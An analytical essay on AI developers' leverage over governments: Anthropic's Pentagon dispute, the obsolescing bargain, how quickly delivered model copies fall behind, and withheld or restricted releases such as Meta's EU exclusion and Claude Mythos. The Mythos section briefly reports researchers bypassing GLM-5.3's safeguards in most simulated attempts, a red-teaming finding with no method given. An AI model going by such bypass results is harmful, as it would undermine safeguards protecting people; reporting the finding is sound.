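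In the earlier example of the interior ministry, a developer did better by complying than by refusing only if c < (p − q)F. Here c is what Anthropic would have lost, in money and principle, by dropping the bans, F is the damage from the measures, and p and q are the chances of punishment after refusing and after complying. Since p was high and Anthropic still refused, it must have considered c very large, expected the courts to reduce F, or doubted that complying would protect it (a high q).

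Lin found some support for a high q. Government lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that accepting the Department's terms would not have protected the company. That seems too strong a conclusion about February, because Hegseth had tied the punishment to the contract clause and Michael was still trying to close a deal after the label was in place. The lawyers made their argument months later, so it is weak evidence of what officials would have done if Amodei had said yes.

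The copy on the Department's networks gave Anthropic almost no leverage, because the company could not withdraw it. Anthropic's bargaining power came from contracts and from future versions, which only it could make. The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens that power, since a developer's control over its next model can now be a reason to exclude the developer, though exclusion also deprives the Department of that model. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Department may choose its contractors, so even a complete victory in court would not have forced the military to keep buying Claude.

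Anthropic's refusal could achieve only so much because the military had other suppliers. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so any company replacing Anthropic would face the same demand. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". If he was right, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company opposed but did little to stop the military from using another model for them.

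## Withholding newer versions

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign investors lose power over the governments that host them. Before a company builds a copper mine, it can take its money elsewhere, so a government that cannot mine the copper itself has to offer good terms. Once the mine is open, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes, add conditions or seize the site. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, because the original deal goes out of date once the investor has committed its money.

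The model fits the nationalisations of the early 1970s, when developing countries took over many foreign mines and oil fields. It fits manufacturing much less well, according to *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004). In Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest when foreign companies first wanted to enter the market. The companies then gained power, partly by continuing to promise more technology and partly because local suppliers and dealers came to rely on them. A study of India between 1973 and 1985 likewise found that foreign companies with more advanced technology were better at keeping their terms from worsening over successive negotiations.

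A developer that has delivered a copy of its weights to a state is in some ways like the owner of a finished mine, because it has spent the money and cannot take the asset back. But a seized mine produces the same copper as before, whereas a copied model falls behind as developers release better ones. A developer that keeps improving its models can therefore still bargain by offering or withholding newer versions. The D.C. Circuit made a similar point, writing that the Pentagon could not use AI "trapped in amber". If progress stopped, the state's copy would be as good as anything the developer could withhold.

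### How fast a copy falls behind

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a copy that was the best available model m months ago trails the current best by a factor of

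2^(m/3.6)

Measured by how long a task takes a person, the newest model can handle tasks about 3 times as long as a six-month-old copy can, and about 10 times as long as a year-old copy can. If the newest model can handle 20-hour tasks, the six-month-old copy can handle tasks of about six hours, and the year-old copy tasks of about two.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data in September and got 5.5 months for closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run trend at six to seven months.

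| Doubling time | Copy 3 months old | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 | 102 |
| 5.5 months (Mozilla, closed models) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 21 |
| 7 months (slow end of METR's long-run trend) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11 |

The figures for two years are the least reliable, because small differences in the doubling time compound. The choice of period seems to matter more than the details of METR's method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the twelve-month factor between 8 and 13.

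### Why a tenfold gap is not a tenfold loss

A copy whose time horizon is a tenth of the newest version's has not necessarily lost nine-tenths of its value. METR warned that doubling the time horizon does not double how much work a model can automate. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50 per cent of the time, but some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it.

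Equal ratios can also represent unequal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for models. A copy that trails by a factor of ten could therefore be slightly or far less capable, depending on where it started.

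The tasks also differ from most government work. Models have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. An agency that needs good judgement may therefore gain less from a new version than METR's trend suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam (2026) estimated that, at an 80 per cent success rate, benchmark trends implied time horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work. The estimate is rough because it compares quite different sets of tasks, but its direction agrees with METR's own warnings.

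An old copy may lose almost no value for the interior ministry in the earlier example, which wanted to sort private messages. A person can decide in a few seconds whether a message criticises the government, and a model that can do it today will still be able to in two years. Citizens might invent slang or switch to coded language, but the ministry could retrain the copy on fresh examples.

Hacking is different because a model's usefulness depends on what the other side has. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a year-old copy to look for flaws in a foreign bank's software, while the bank uses a new model to find and repair them. The copy is as capable as when it was delivered, but the bank may have already repaired most of the flaws it can find. If the developer refused to supply newer versions, the agency would suffer much more than the ministry.

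### Slowing the ageing by further training

A holder with good engineers and enough chips does not have to leave its copy unchanged. If further training doubles the copy's time horizon every h months, the copy trails by

2^(m/3.6 − m/h)

If h is 7.2 months, which is half the frontier's pace, the copy trails by a factor of 3.2 after a year instead of 10. If h is 3.6 months, the holder keeps up with the frontier and no longer needs the developer.

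Few states could improve their copy of a model fast enough to keep pace with the leading developers, because that takes roughly the research staff and computing budget of a leading developer. A state may do better on a narrow task. For example, a military that only needs to read satellite photographs could improve its copy at that task with data the developer has never had. If it could get answers from a newer model, it could also use distillation to transfer some of that model's abilities to its copy.

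### The most a refusal can cost a state

A state that cannot get a developer's newest model will use the best alternative it has. Its loss from withholding is therefore

loss = V_new − max(V_copy, V_other)

where V_new is the value to the state of the newest model, V_copy is the value of the old copy it holds, and V_other is the value of the best model it can get from another supplier, after the cost of switching. If another supplier's model is at least as good as the one withheld, the loss is zero.

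Suppose the newest model is always worth 100 to the state. The copy it holds starts at 100 and loses 5 a month, and another supplier offers a model worth 80. These values are invented.

| Months without a new version | Value of the copy | Loss if there is no other supplier | Loss with the other supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

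The state loses nothing on the first day of withholding, because its copy is still current. Its loss then grows for four months and levels off at 20, when the state switches supplier. The developer may lose the state's payments immediately, so a short dispute over a delivered copy favors the state. With hosted access, the state has no copy to fall back on, so it would lose 20 from the day the developer closed its account, or 100 if it had no other supplier.

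The best open-weight models set a minimum for V_other, because a developer's refusal cannot keep a state from downloading them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. By this measure, a stolen or delivered copy of a closed model more than about three months old is no better than a free download, and withholding leaves a state about three months behind. At METR's doubling time, that lag is a factor of 1.8. A state that insisted on an American open-weight model would have to use Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, equivalent to a factor of 3.2 to 3.8. All these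 figures compare publicly available models, and developers may have better unreleased ones.

### Meta's multimodal models and the European Union

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A month earlier, Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Meta on behalf of the EU, had asked the company to delay training its models on public posts by European Facebook and Instagram users, and Meta had paused the plan.

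Meta published the first of these models, part of Llama 3.2, that September. Its licence withheld rights to the multimodal versions from people living in the EU and companies based there, though Europeans could use other companies' products that contained them. Text-only versions stayed available. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion.

Legal caution explains part of this. A company that trains on millions of Europeans' photographs and posts risks large fines under EU privacy law if a regulator later decides it had no right to use them. But Meta planned to release the models in Britain, whose privacy law was nearly identical. The company said it saw less uncertainty there, so it was reacting to regulators' behavior as well as to the law.

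Meta also stood to gain from making the refusal public because it wanted European regulators to approve training on public posts. In September 2024, it and other companies called for quicker and more consistent decisions in an open letter, warning that Europe would otherwise miss out on AI. Meta appears to have used the refusal as leverage, though it never formally offered to release the models in exchange for a decision.

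The refusal does not appear to have won any concession. European privacy regulators issued a joint opinion on AI training in December 2024. Meta announced the following April that it would start training on Europeans' public posts, and said the opinion supported its approach. But the regulators were answering a request from Ireland, and many other companies wanted the same guidance. Meta also kept the exclusion in Llama 4's licence after the opinion came out.

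Europe did not lose much either. Mistral published Pixtral, an open-weight model that could read images, two weeks before Llama 3.2 came out, so the value of the alternative (V_other) was already close to that of the new version (V_new). Meta also published the weights for everyone else, so a European government that really wanted them faced only a licence restriction.

### Excluding Chinese customers

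OpenAI never officially offered its models in China, but many Chinese programmers used them through other countries. In June 2024 the company told these users that it would start blocking their traffic on 9 July. Chinese AI developers, including Alibaba and Zhipu, quickly offered them discounts and help switching to their models.

Anthropic went further in September 2025. It already refused service in China, and it now barred companies anywhere that were more than 50 per cent owned by companies based in China or other unsupported countries. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help China's military or to develop competing models through distillation. The company later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars.

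Both companies aimed to keep a useful product from a rival, whatever that rival did. Neither made a demand of China's government or promised to stop if it complied, so this was not coercion in Schelling's sense. A Chinese-owned company could get its account back only by changing its owners, not its behaviour.

The motives were mixed. Anthropic's security argument was consistent with its long-standing support for controls on chip exports to China, but the policy also protected its business, because a company that distils Claude can sell a cheaper competitor. OpenAI gave up less than China's population suggests, since Chinese rules already required companies to register public chatbots with the government, and no leading American model had completed that registration.

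The exclusions did not fully work, as the distillation campaigns against Claude showed. Users who could not get around them had increasingly good Chinese models to use instead. The exclusions may still have slowed Chinese developers, since fake accounts are costly and unreliable, but nobody can observe how good those developers' models would have been without them.

### The restricted release of Mythos

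When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains the decision from Anthropic's side. The company considered Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It expected other developers to build models with the same ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

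Most of the participants were American. They included Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, Schaefer (2026) reported in May in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. European banks, software companies and governments could not use the model to test their own defences. British authorities, however, were already running their own tests in April, when EU authorities could learn almost nothing about the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

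There is no public sign that Anthropic was using access to get something from the EU. It neither asked Brussels to weaken the AI Act nor offered the model in exchange for a favour. The safety explanation is also plausible, because each new participant is another organisation that might misuse the model or lose control of its account. But safety does not explain why a large American bank was a better choice than a large European one. Anthropic probably found the American companies easier to trust because it knew them, and several were its customers or investors.

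White House concerns were also part of the background to the EU's exclusion, according to Schaefer. *Anthropic Mythos Model*, from the telecommunications trade site TeckNexus, goes further and states that the European Commission was told to seek American permission before getting any access. If so, European officials who asked Anthropic for the model were in effect negotiating with Washington.

By June, Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Glasswing, according to Outlook Business. The US government then barred foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but its directive did not settle which existing participants could keep the older Mythos Preview. The American companies Cisco and Dragos kept it, while ENISA was left out. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* argues that this left Anthropic to decide case by case who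 could use one of the most capable security models in existence. Anthropic did have some discretion, but having just received an order aimed at foreigners, it would have taken a serious legal risk by giving a foreign agency access that the order did not clearly allow.

The head start lasted less than five months. By late August, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in that comparison, but the US government's testing centre also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. In August, Britain's AI institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in this field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models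 are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

European governments could then download a model with some of the abilities they had asked Anthropic for in the spring. The delay still mattered, because criminals and rival states got GLM-5.3 on the same day as European defenders. American companies had spent those months repairing their software. Many of their repairs also protected Europeans who used the same programs, but they did not protect systems that only European banks and agencies run.

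### Can a developer afford to refuse?

A threat to withhold a model works only if the state believes that the developer would carry it out. That depends first on how much of its revenue the developer would lose. In August 2025, just before Anthropic tightened its rules on Chinese ownership, its annualised revenue was about $5 billion. If the rules cost it $300 million, that was 6 per cent of its revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts its annualised revenue a year later at more than $65 billion, of which $300 million is less than half of one per cent. Sales to Chinese-owned companies would probably have grown too, but a developer with many customers can generally afford to lose any one of them. Losing a government is harder if it can frighten other customers away, as the Pentagon did.

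Refusing is also cheaper when computing power is scarce. A developer that already uses all its chips can give a refused customer's share to someone else and may lose almost no revenue. This applies only to hosted access. An installed model runs on the government's own chips, so most of what the government pays is profit, and the developer loses all of that profit if it withholds the next version.

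Competing models weaken the threat to withhold newer versions, even if the developer is willing to bear the cost of carrying it out. Cloutier and colleagues argue that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's business. Mozilla's September report found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed one and cost 60 per cent as much. A state refused a closed model may therefore save money by switching, which would partly offset the loss in quality.

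Leading developers could jointly refuse to serve a state, which would lower V_other for anyone who did not want an open-weight model. But competition law makes it risky for companies to agree not to serve a customer. Each developer would also be tempted to take the customer the others had refused. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on the day Trump banned Anthropic.

### What the home state can forbid or compel

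A developer can bargain with its newest model only if it is free to supply that model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that in June Anthropic was under export controls and on a Pentagon blacklist at the same time. While the controls lasted, Anthropic could not have promised European governments Mythos 5 in return for anything, so withholding the model gave it no leverage over them.

The home state can also be a developer's most useful ally. In the 1980s, foreign oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program partly by getting the US government to take their side, according to Eden and colleagues. They also moved their rigs out of the country and cancelled new investments, much as an AI developer might withhold newer models. An American developer in a dispute with the EU might get similar help from Washington. But the oil companies' rigs were not subject to American export controls.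 A government that can decide where a model goes may prefer to trade access for something it wants, such as lower tariffs or support against China, without pursuing the developer's demands.

A developer's home government might compel it to supply a model. If a court upheld an order under the Defense Production Act, the developer could not lawfully refuse the government a model it was already selling to others. It could avoid creating a new version, or keep one for internal research and argue that it was not yet a product, but it would then lose the revenue from selling that version to other customers.

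Compulsion is least effective for models that do not exist yet. Officials can check whether a company has delivered a finished model, but they would struggle to tell whether engineers ordered to build a better one were doing their best. Some engineers might resign, and the government would have to find qualified replacements. A developer whose staff share its objections therefore keeps some bargaining power, even against its home state, unless the government can get an equally good model from a more willing company.
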